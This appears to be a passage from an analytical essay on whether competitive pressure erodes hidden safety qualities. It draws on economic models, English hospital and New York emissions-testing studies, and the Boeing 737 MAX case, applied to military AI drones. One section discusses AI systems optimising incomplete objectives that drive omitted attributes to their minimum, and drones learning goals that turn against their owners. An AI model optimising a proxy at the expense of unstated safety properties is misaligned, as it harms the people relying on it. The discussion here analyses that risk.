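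Competition can also reduce effort on a task that is measured, if the measurement is noisy enough. In slides for the paper, Bénabou and Tirole (2015) consider an employer who measures two tasks, *A* and *B*, with more noise in the measure of *A*. Competition lowers effort on *A* and raises it on *B* if *g*·*r*·σ*A*²/(1 + *r*·σ*B*²) exceeds Δθ*A*/Δθ*B*, where σ*A*² and σ*B*² are the noise variances. If talent counts equally in both tasks, *g* is 0.5, and *r* and σ*B*² are both 1, the noise variance of *A* must be more than four times that of *B*, so a safety score only slightly less reliable than a hit rate would not meet the condition.

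Some competition can be better than none. Bénabou and Tirole find that a single employer with no rivals sets bonuses too low for less talented workers, so welfare is highest at an intermediate level of competition. When the tasks complement each other, welfare is always higher under competition than with a single employer. If workers are equally talented but differ in their commitment to the unmeasured task, competition either raises welfare or leaves it unchanged.

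They have better evidence that competition increases variable pay than that such pay harms unmeasured work. Two episodes of deregulation in US banking, for instance, increased variable pay and lowered fixed pay. The evidence of harm includes opinion surveys. In one, 26 percent of financial professionals believed that their company's pay plans encouraged employees to compromise ethical standards or break the law.

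Military AI fits this model only in part. Companies that build it compete for engineers, and may well pay them for visible results. But a state racing another state is not competing for staff. The simplest effect of a rival's progress is to make measured performance more valuable. If *B* rises from 2 to 2.5, the army's own best reward rises from 1 to 1.5, and *h* falls to 0.33, as it did when employers competed for talent.

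In that case the army may not have made a mistake. Facing a more dangerous enemy, it has decided that accuracy is worth some loss of hidden safety, and it would give up some safety even if it could see *h* perfectly. This is a serious objection to treating every such loss as a failure of incentives. The objection is weaker when the harm falls on foreign civilians, whose losses may not be included in the army's *A*. Bénabou and Tirole leave harm to outsiders out of their main model and note that including it would only strengthen their result.

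### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

So far *d*, the builder's return on hidden work, has been a fixed number. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows why a market may keep it low. In his example, owners of used cars know whether their cars are good but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

Suppose car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every sale would benefit both. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. If the price falls, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, so the average car is still worth less than its price and no cars are sold.

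Akerlof's sellers cannot change the quality of their cars, while a drone builder chooses how much hidden work to do, but the incentive is similar. If an army pays for the average tamper resistance it expects from the industry, a careful builder bears the whole cost of its care and shares the benefit with careless rivals. Its higher bid then looks like inefficiency to the army.

The example also assumes that sellers know the quality of their goods, but a drone builder may be as unsure as the army about the goal its drone has learned. Akerlof notes that trade resumes when both sides have the same estimate of quality, at a price that reflects that estimate. The army would still buy drones, but a builder would have little commercial reason to investigate their goals unless it could prove what it found.

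Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, which works for a faulty gearbox but less well for a drone that attacks its owner's troops. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere, so the value of future sales can keep a seller honest, but only if customers find out that they have been let down.

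A simple model of repeated sales shows how much the chance of discovery matters. Suppose a builder earns a profit π each year from honest work and can save a further *c* by skimping on a hidden property. Each year there is a chance *q* that a failure exposes the skimping, after which the army never buys from it again. The builder values a dollar next year at δ dollars today. Honest work is worth π/(1 − δ) in total, and skimping until caught is worth (π + *c*)/(1 − δ(1 − *q*)). Honesty pays if

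π/*c* ≥ (1 − δ)/(δ·*q*)

With δ = 0.95, the profit has to be only about a tenth of the saving if the chance of exposure each year is 1 in 2. It has to be about five times the saving if the chance is 1 in 100, and about fifty-three times if it is 1 in 1,000. Reputation can therefore protect a property that fails often enough for customers to notice, but it gives only weak protection to one that fails once in a generation. Heavy use strengthens that protection by making faults more likely to appear. A fault that appears once in 10,000 sorties has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a year of 100 sorties, but a 26 percent chance in a year of 3,000. Even then, someone has to trace the failure to the builder, which is difficult if the drone's wreckage is behind enemy lines.

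Race pressure can weaken this protection further. Competition on price reduces profit, π. A company that expects to go out of business if it misses the next contract also cares less about later years, which lowers δ. If δ falls to 0.8, the profit needed at a 1 in 100 chance of exposure rises from about five times the saving to twenty-five times. On the other hand, a supplier in a long relationship with a single buyer has more to lose, and an army can question a supplier it has long dealt with in ways that a used-car buyer cannot question a seller.

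Professional norms are harder to put in a formula. Bénabou and Tirole include them, along with fear of stigma and personal legal liability, in a fixed motive for unmeasured work, which is *d* in the drone example. But norms may change as competition intensifies. In the banking survey, 36 percent of employees with less than ten years' experience thought people might have to break rules to succeed, compared with 18 percent of those with more than twenty. Bénabou and Tirole interpret this as a change of culture, but it could also mean that the more cynical employees leave early.

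Other norms set a minimum for *h* that does not change with the rewards for other qualities. An engineer who refuses to approve a drone below a certain standard will still refuse when accuracy is rewarded more.

### Objectives that leave something out

The same question arises when the worker is an AI system. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that AI designers, like people who write contracts, have to turn their goals into something that can guide behaviour, and that much is lost in the process. An army's contract for a military drone may omit a property, and the builder may then train the drone on a reward that also omits it.

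In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens to the omitted properties. They describe the world by *L* attributes that a person cares about. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only *J* of these attributes (*J* < *L*), and the machine keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

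Their first theorem holds that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled. This argument works only if the omitted attribute uses some of the same resources as the others and the optimiser gives it no weight. A builder with a positive *d* gives it a little weight, so in the table *h* falls gradually instead of dropping straight to its minimum.

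Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this outcome is unsurprising and "may not even be suboptimal". Whether it is suboptimal depends on how bad the minimum is. In one of their examples, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the system optimises only two and the others can fall to zero, the two reach about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. If a rule keeps every attribute at 3 or more, the total is 18.8, which recovers most of the loss even though the system still optimises only two attributes.

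Their second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Suppose that, for every level of benefit *u*, the set of feasible states at least as good as *u* is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Then optimising any incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off than any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. The theorem also shows that there is no such guarantee without compactness. The sets are compact if, for example, benefits and costs add up attribute by attribute, each attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources per unit, and the benefit of each further unit, relative to the resources it takes, shrinks towards zero.

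The theorem concerns a machine that optimises indefinitely, but weapons programmes have limited money and engineering time. In the recommendation example, the total benefit first rises, then levels off and falls. A programme that stops early might never reach the decline, but good early results would encourage its managers to continue.

The paper proposes holding the omitted attributes constant, but acknowledges that this is hard when there are many of them and nobody has a list. Another remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals, so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees an improvement only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. An army in a race is likely to want faster development and fewer pauses for review. The remedy also assumes that the person can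 see the current state of every attribute at each revision, including those missing from the objective, but an army lacks this information about a hidden safety property.

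## What happened when hidden quality in markets was measured

Researchers can test these models only on a quality that buyers could not see when they bought but that somebody recorded. Hospital deaths meet that condition because staff record them whether or not anyone publishes the figures.

### English hospitals in the 1990s

In 1991 the British government divided the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) into buyers and sellers. Local health authorities bought care for their populations, and hospitals competed for the contracts, mainly on price. The buyers also wanted shorter waiting times, which they could see. They knew very little about the quality of treatment, and no outside regulator checked it.

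In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) measured unseen hospital quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died. Those figures became public only in 1999, after the hospital market had closed. According to a University of Bristol summary of an earlier version, the researchers measured competition in three ways, all based on the number of other hospitals within a 30-minute drive.

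A simple comparison of hospitals with many and few rivals would mislead, because city hospitals differ from rural ones in other ways. But the policy also changed over time. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then actively discouraged it. Propper and colleagues could therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

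effect = (*D*many,on − *D*many,off) − (*D*few,on − *D*few,off)

*D* is the death rate, "many" and "few" refer to rivals, and "on" and "off" refer to the policy. In an invented example, if hospitals with many rivals had death rates of 22 percent under competition and 18 percent without it, and those with few rivals had 20 and 17 percent, the effect would be (22 − 18) − (20 − 17) = 1 percentage point. The subtraction removes any lasting difference between city and country hospitals, and the effect of a new drug that helps everyone equally. The method fails if something else changed at the same time and affected the two groups differently.

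Death rates were higher where hospitals had more rivals, and the gap was widest around 1995, when competition peaked. Waiting times fell in the same markets. Over the whole period, the total harm outweighed the lives saved by better medical technology, a gain that the trade publication Hospital Healthcare put at 7 percent. An earlier study by the same group averaged over three years and found only slightly higher mortality.

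Hidden quality worsened while visible quality improved in the same hospitals, as the strong claim predicts. Propper and colleagues concluded that the hospitals had cut hidden quality to improve visible quality.

However, ambulances generally take heart-attack patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so a low death rate would have attracted few of them even if everyone had known about it. Hospitals may have neglected these patients because they could not go elsewhere, rather than because buyers did not know the death rates. The Bristol summary adds that hospitals might have improved care for patients who could choose, in which case overall quality could have risen.

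The incentives were also weak, because hospitals could not keep a surplus. Researchers who studied the market from the inside found little measurable change of any kind. Both facts make a large effect on deaths somewhat surprising.

### Fixed prices and published figures

The government reintroduced competition in the 2000s under different rules, and the results reversed. From 2006, family doctors had to offer patients a choice of at least four hospitals for planned treatment. The government now set the prices, so hospitals could not compete on price, and in 2007 it opened a website with information on quality, including death rates.

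*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) studied 162 hospitals, each discharging about 68,000 patients a year. Death rates were higher where more hospitals competed before the reform, and lower there afterwards. Patients in competitive areas also had shorter stays, at no greater cost. *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011), a review of both periods, reports an estimated gain of about 4,800 years of life a year. It also reports that Cooper and co-authors (2011) found fewer heart-attack deaths with more competition, whichever of 13 measures of competition they used.

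Publishing the figures may not fully explain why competition went from harmful to helpful. In *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS*, Propper thinks the contrast highlights the importance of information, but she also lists other things that changed between the two periods. Prices were no longer negotiable, well-run hospitals could keep their surpluses, and NHS funding was growing by about 5 percent a year after a decade of limited growth.

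A model of hospital behaviour by Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, helps to separate price from information. In a simplified version that leaves out waiting times, a hospital raises its quality until

(*p* − *c*)·*s* + *a* = *k*

Here *p* is the fixed price per patient, *c* is the cost of treating one more patient, *s* is the number of extra patients that a small increase in quality attracts, *k* is the cost of that increase, and *a* is the staff's own wish to treat people well. Competition raises *s* because patients can leave a bad hospital more easily.

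Let *k* equal the level of quality, so that each improvement costs more than the last, and let *a* be 1. If the hospital earns 0.5 on each extra patient, doubling *s* from 1 to 2 raises quality from 1.5 to 2. If it loses 0.5 on each extra patient, doubling *s* lowers quality from 0.5 to 0, because better care attracts more patients and the hospital loses money on them. If nobody can see quality, *s* is zero and quality stays at 1, whatever the fixed price.

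So published figures help only if the price also covers the cost of the patients they attract. The last case also shows that hidden quality does not fall merely because hospitals compete. For it to fall, either the effort to cut waiting times must make good care harder to provide, as in the multitask model, or price competition must leave less money for good care. Both could have happened in the 1990s, and we cannot tell from the two English reforms which mattered more.

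It is also unclear how much effect the published figures had. Bevan and Skellern cite evidence that patients made little use of them and relied on their own experience and their family doctors, who had no trustworthy figures either. Yet hospitals with lower death rates and shorter waits gained more patients after 2006. Perhaps some doctors knew enough to steer patients towards these hospitals.

### Hips and knees

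Bevan and Skellern call the studies of the 2006 reform serious and rigorous, but object that the reform gave patients a choice of hospital for planned surgery, while the researchers measured mostly emergency deaths. A hospital can be good at planned surgery and bad at emergency care, or the reverse. Bevan and Skellern plotted hospitals' overall death rates against patients' own reports of their recovery from hernia and hip operations and found no significant relation.

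They also suggested that managers who compete for planned surgery may neglect other wards, a problem known as effort diversion. The studies found no sign of such neglect in the death rates, which Bevan and Skellern regard as a key result. They were less worried that a national heart disease programme, begun in 2000, could have skewed the findings, because Gaynor and colleagues had found that competition was still associated with lower mortality when they excluded heart attacks.

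Moscelli and colleagues later studied planned surgery. They compared how often patients returned to hospital as emergencies within 28 days of going home, at hospitals with many and few rivals, before and after the 2006 reform. For a hospital with the average number of rivals, relative to one with none, the reform raised this rate after hip replacements by 0.57 percentage points from a base of 5.72 percent, an increase of about a tenth. After knee replacements, the rate rose by 0.30 points from a base of 1.9 percent, or about a sixth. They found no effect for heart bypass surgery.

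The estimates depend partly on a correction for how patients chose hospitals, because sicker patients may choose differently in ways the records do not show. Without this correction, the estimated effect on knee patients would have been half as large.

Waiting times for hip and knee replacements rose more at hospitals with more rivals, the opposite of the 1990s result. Moscelli and colleagues suspect that the fixed prices caused this. By their rough calculation, hospitals lost more money on each hip or knee replacement than on each bypass, and in their model competition lowers quality under that condition.

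This finding doesn't fit a simple version of the argument that competition erodes hidden qualities first. Deaths after heart attacks and broken hips fell under the reform, although those patients hardly choose their hospital. Other research had found that patients avoided hospitals with high readmission rates, yet readmissions after planned hip replacements rose. Hospitals seem to have moved effort away from a kind of quality that buyers could at least partly see but that lost money. An army buying weapons could likewise publish a demanding safety standard and still get less safety if it pays less than the standard costs to meet.

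### When the checkers compete

In some markets, the product is an inspection. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state wants honest results, but the car's owner chooses the garage, pays for the test and wants a pass. The garage wants the owner's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages and other testing sites from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose car failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same site the next year. Each additional site within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 after controlling for neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage.

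These numbers look tiny because 93 percent of cars passed anyway. Of every 100,000 cars, 7,000 failed, and with one more competitor about 70 of those, or one in a hundred, would have passed. Those 70 are probably a smaller share of all the cars that should have failed, since some of those cars passed fraudulently. Earlier researchers, who studied an older test of exhaust gases, estimated that testers fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. If the figure were 50 percent here, 14,000 cars should have failed, and the 70 would be one in two hundred of them.

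Pass rates could be higher near competing garages for reasons other than cheating, partly because garages do not choose their locations at random. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as sites run by police departments and utilities. These sites had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more testers nearby.

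A change in the test rules gave stronger evidence. When a modern car's computer detects a fault, it stores a code and turns on a warning light. A mechanic can clear both, but the computer then marks some self-checks as incomplete until the car has driven far enough to repeat them. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made it much harder to pass a newer car by clearing its codes. Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points on the older cars and made almost no difference on the newer ones.

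Each nearby competitor raised a new business's pass rate by about 0.29 points, four times the effect on an established one. Nearly three quarters of new businesses stopped testing within two years, so they had to win customers quickly, and they couldn't do it by charging less because prices were fixed. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits to catch cheating, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but this was not enough to remove the effect of competition.

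The testing evidence also suggests that negotiable prices alone do not explain the harm in hospitals in the 1990s. Testers had no price to compete on, but they still gave paying customers what those customers could see, and sacrificed accuracy that the state could not easily check. The parallel is imperfect, because a driver with a dirty car gains from a false pass, while a health authority gained nothing from extra deaths.

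Elsewhere, competition seems to discourage misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) found that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but the decline was significant only where they faced competitors. That makes sense if customers dislike the misconduct and find out about it. The first condition failed in emissions testing, where customers could often expect leniency from a garage but wanted it.

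### From hospitals and garages to weapons

An armed force buying drones is in some ways like a health authority of the 1990s. It negotiates price and delivery and can count hits, as the authority could count weeks of waiting, but it may have no figures on how well the drones resist tampering. Weapons inspection can resemble emissions testing if a contractor chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its drone. A race could make this worse because the army also wants the drone to pass early, whereas New York did not want dirty cars on the road.

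The hospital studies bear more directly on competition among military contractors than on the race between states, because states do not compete with each other on price, while contractors may. If hospitals neglected heart-attack patients because price competition had squeezed their budgets, a state that spends more to keep up with a rival may avoid that cause of harm. A rival's progress puts pressure on a state mainly by creating urgency, which neither the English reforms nor the New York tests involved.

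As a single buyer, a defence ministry can demand a supplier's records and refuse to pay without them, which a driver or a patient cannot do. But Propper reports that in the NHS, family doctors who held their own budgets seemed to strike better deals than the larger health authorities, perhaps because the doctors could keep what they saved and did not have to worry about keeping the local hospital open. A ministry with only two or three drone makers also has to worry about keeping them in business.

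Secrecy rules out England's 2007 remedy of publishing the figures on a website, because a public list of weaknesses in a drone's software would help the enemy most. A ministry could still collect the figures and read them in private, because it is the buyer.

Collecting safety records may be harder than publishing them. Heart attacks are common enough that a hospital's death rate becomes informative after a year or two, although it is still noisy at small hospitals. If a drone attacks its owner's troops once in a war, that is too few events to calculate a meaningful rate, and a failure that has not yet happened may have no records at all. These studies measured failures that were frequent, harmful and already recorded, and they show that suppliers can neglect hidden quality when buyers do not see the records.

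## The Boeing 737 MAX and its flight-control software

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before this fault killed anyone, whereas deaths in English hospitals were common enough to count every year.

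Investigators later obtained Boeing's emails and test notes, which show what people inside the company knew at the time. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records and on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident reports. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is often accusatory, but it cites a document or an interview for most of its allegations.

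### Why Boeing kept the 737

In December 2010, Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. The following month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. He thought the right answer was probably a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

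That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to say he was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. In July, American ordered 260 Airbus jets, half of them A320neos. Boeing had by then changed its mind about re-engining the 737, so American also committed to 100 of the re-engined planes. In August, Boeing announced the MAX with commitments for 496 aircraft.

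This is unusually clear evidence of race pressure, since a rival's sales led Boeing to reverse a stated plan within seven months. Cost also favoured the MAX. An industry analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the old one about $3 billion. But Albaugh presumably knew the rough costs in January, when he still leaned towards a new aircraft.

The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines higher and further forward, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Airbus had also put new engines on an old design, which is not unsafe in itself.

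### How the software worked

Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. When a sensor on the fuselage showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose without a command from the pilots.

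The MAX carried two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in level flight.

In March 2016, two senior managers approved a change that gave MCAS more authority over the stabiliser at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet the requirements of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for behaviour near a stall. Aircraft fly slowly just after take-off, when they have little height to lose. According to the House committee, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of the effects of possible failures after the change.

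MCAS could also activate repeatedly, pushing the nose down again after the pilots raised it if the sensor still showed a steep angle. If each activation moves the stabiliser by *a* units and the pilots undo only *b* units before the next one, the stabiliser is *n*(*a* − *b*) units out of position after *n* rounds of this. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, four rounds leave it 4 units out, compared with 3 from a single activation. Giving MCAS greater authority over the stabiliser raises *a*, and alarms that distract the pilots lower *b*.

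The day before the Indonesian crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to Lion Air's aircraft. On its next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

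The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off with 189 people on board. In Ethiopia, the left sensor failed after a normal take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. In both crashes, one false reading triggered MCAS, its greater authority made each push harder to correct at low speed, and the repeated pushes gave the pilots little chance to recover.

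Poor maintenance probably contributed to the first crash. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the workshop that had rebuilt the sensor, and the mechanic's photographs of his repair showed a different aircraft. But the Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before its last flight.

### A million dollars for each aircraft

Airlines that already flew the previous 737 wanted their pilots to move to the MAX with little retraining. Boeing's chief project engineer told the committee that approval for training without a flight simulator was a "design objective". Under its December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have to discount each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

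MCAS threatened that objective. According to minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function. The staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabiliser.

Boeing already had reason to think pilots needed more training. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents on MCAS. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or ordinary pilots about it, and Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents.

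On 30 March 2016, hours after the managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request didn't know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

That August the FAA provisionally accepted training without a simulator, and estimated that the computer course would take about two hours. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping develop the training. The chief technical pilot, who had talked at least one airline out of simulator training, later told a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

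Boeing cut other safety work too. In 2012 it removed 2,000 hours of repeat testing of the aircraft's electronics. In 2013 its managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one, because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

Boeing's test pilot had already done the hidden work of finding the problem in 2012, but telling the FAA might have led to simulator training and a $1 million discount on every Southwest aircraft. The contract therefore gave Boeing a financial reason not to reveal a hidden safety problem, whether or not either side intended this. This incentive differs from the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which hidden work suffers because it takes time from measured work.

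### Who knew what

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers, whom it calls authorised representatives, check on its behalf that a design meets its rules. Several of these representatives at Boeing knew facts that the FAA did not.

| Fact | Inside Boeing | FAA | Pilots before the first crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS existed | Known in the MAX programme | Knew, but had no complete picture until its review of early 2019 | Not told |
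| It had greater authority after March 2016 | Two senior managers approved it | Officials who approved the manual change did not know | Not told |
| A test pilot had reacted too slowly | At least four authorised representatives knew | No evidence that Boeing told it | Not told |
| It could activate repeatedly | Engineers discussed the danger in 2016 | The representative who raised it did not inform the FAA | Not told |
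| An alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet | Known from August 2017 | Learned after the first crash | Not told |

Even at Boeing, the people making decisions did not always know the risk. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted slowly. He told the committee that he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised.

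After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is roughly what later happened.

Outside reviewers also found that the FAA had understood too little about MCAS. In 2019 the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included regulators from Europe, China, Brazil and elsewhere. The panel found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), and that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Reuters quoted the panel's finding that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete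 and integrated function".

Secrecy was only part of the problem, because even someone who read every document sent to the FAA might not have understood how dangerous MCAS could be.

### Explanations without a race

The FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing could explain much of the agency's ignorance of MCAS, even without competitive pressure from Airbus. The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that its limitations led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, AVweb reported. FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. An internal FAA review in early 2019 also found no breach of the agency's regulations.

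Boeing's previous airliner, the 787, had similar problems. Regulators grounded it in January 2013 after battery fires. US accident investigators found weak FAA oversight, authorised representatives who missed critical deficiencies, and flawed safety assumptions. The 787 was a new design, not a hurried response to the A320neo, so these weaknesses did not depend on the competition that produced the MAX.

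Still, delegation and competition can act together. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised representatives, 39 percent of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey cannot show whether competition had increased that pressure, but it suggests that the independent check required to defeat the argument's fifth premise was partly carried out by people with reason to fear their employer.

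Another explanation is that Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond. Its test pilots dismissed an authorised representative's concerns about false sensor readings, and FAA guidance assumed a quick response. Engineers could make this mistake at a company with no rivals. The Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours, so inexperience does not obviously explain his failure to recover. The 2012 simulator test gave Boeing a reason to question its assumption, but doing so risked a requirement for extra training, which Boeing feared.

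Some critics blame a change in Boeing's culture after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker. They argue that Boeing began to put financial goals ahead of engineering, and former employees told the committee much the same. That change began 13 years before Airbus launched the A320neo. Unlike the English hospitals, Boeing was also not under financial pressure from low prices, and it could have afforded more safety work. It spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks from 2013 to 2019. A credit-rating agency estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount it promised Southwest was about 7 or 8 percent of the profit on an aircraft.

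Some of what went wrong was plain error that needed no commercial motive. Boeing's software supplier had tied the sensor-disagreement alert to an optional display, and Boeing missed the mistake when it tested the software in 2015, so the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft. The delay in fixing it is harder to excuse. Boeing found the mistake in August 2017, but planned to wait until 2020 to fix it and did not tell its customers.

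A purely commercial explanation is weakest for the decision to have MCAS rely on one sensor. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and after the crashes Boeing planned to connect both to MCAS. The evidence of commercial pressure is much stronger for the decisions about training and disclosure.

The evidence on training and disclosure gives good support to the weak claim that race pressure reduces attention to hidden safety properties. The case also gives some support to the strong claim. Boeing kept the qualities buyers could see, including fuel economy and short training, and had more than 3,600 orders when the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, but it made MCAS more powerful without repeating the failure analysis. However, nobody can say how carefully Boeing would have designed and tested the aircraft without competition from the A320neo. The MAX is also only one programme, examined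 because it ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often competition has this effect.

### After the crashes

By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. If the only benefit of avoiding simulator training had been the $400 million at stake with Southwest, the risk would have made financial sense only if Boeing put the chance of such a loss below about 2 percent. The actual benefit was larger because other customers also wanted cheap training. Even so, a company that understood the odds and cared only about money would probably have paid for the simulators, which suggests that Boeing's managers either did not see the danger or thought it very remote.

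In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. But it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Because the estimate covered decades, a delay of some months may have seemed tolerable. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

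The criminal case concerned what Boeing had told the regulator. In 2021 the US Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. In January 2024, two days before that agreement expired, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, writes in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal.

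In May 2025 the department made a new deal that required no guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) gives its terms as a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November, although he thought the deal failed to secure the accountability needed for safety. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026, so no jury heard the criminal case against the company. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

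In September 2025 the FAA proposed a separate fine of $3.1 million for several safety violations, some linked to the panel incident and others to interference with safety officials' independence. The fine is about a quarter of the estimated profit on one MAX before the crashes. Private lawsuits continue, but another appeals court ruled that investors who accuse Boeing of concealing safety problems had not met the standard for suing as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

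Cassell argues that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. The Lion Air flight that a third pilot saved is some evidence for this. But Boeing described MCAS to airlines in a message in November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash. Written information may not have been enough without simulator practice, which Boeing itself recommended in January 2020.

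The committee wanted to require companies to disclose results like those of the 2012 test. Disclosure would help less if the company could also influence the test. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests were part of the work to return the MAX to service.

### MCAS and learned systems

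MCAS was conventional software, so its engineers could work out from its rules that a false sensor reading would make it push the nose down, perhaps repeatedly. Some of them raised these dangers in 2015 and 2016. If MCAS had been a neural network, they might not have known about the dangers.

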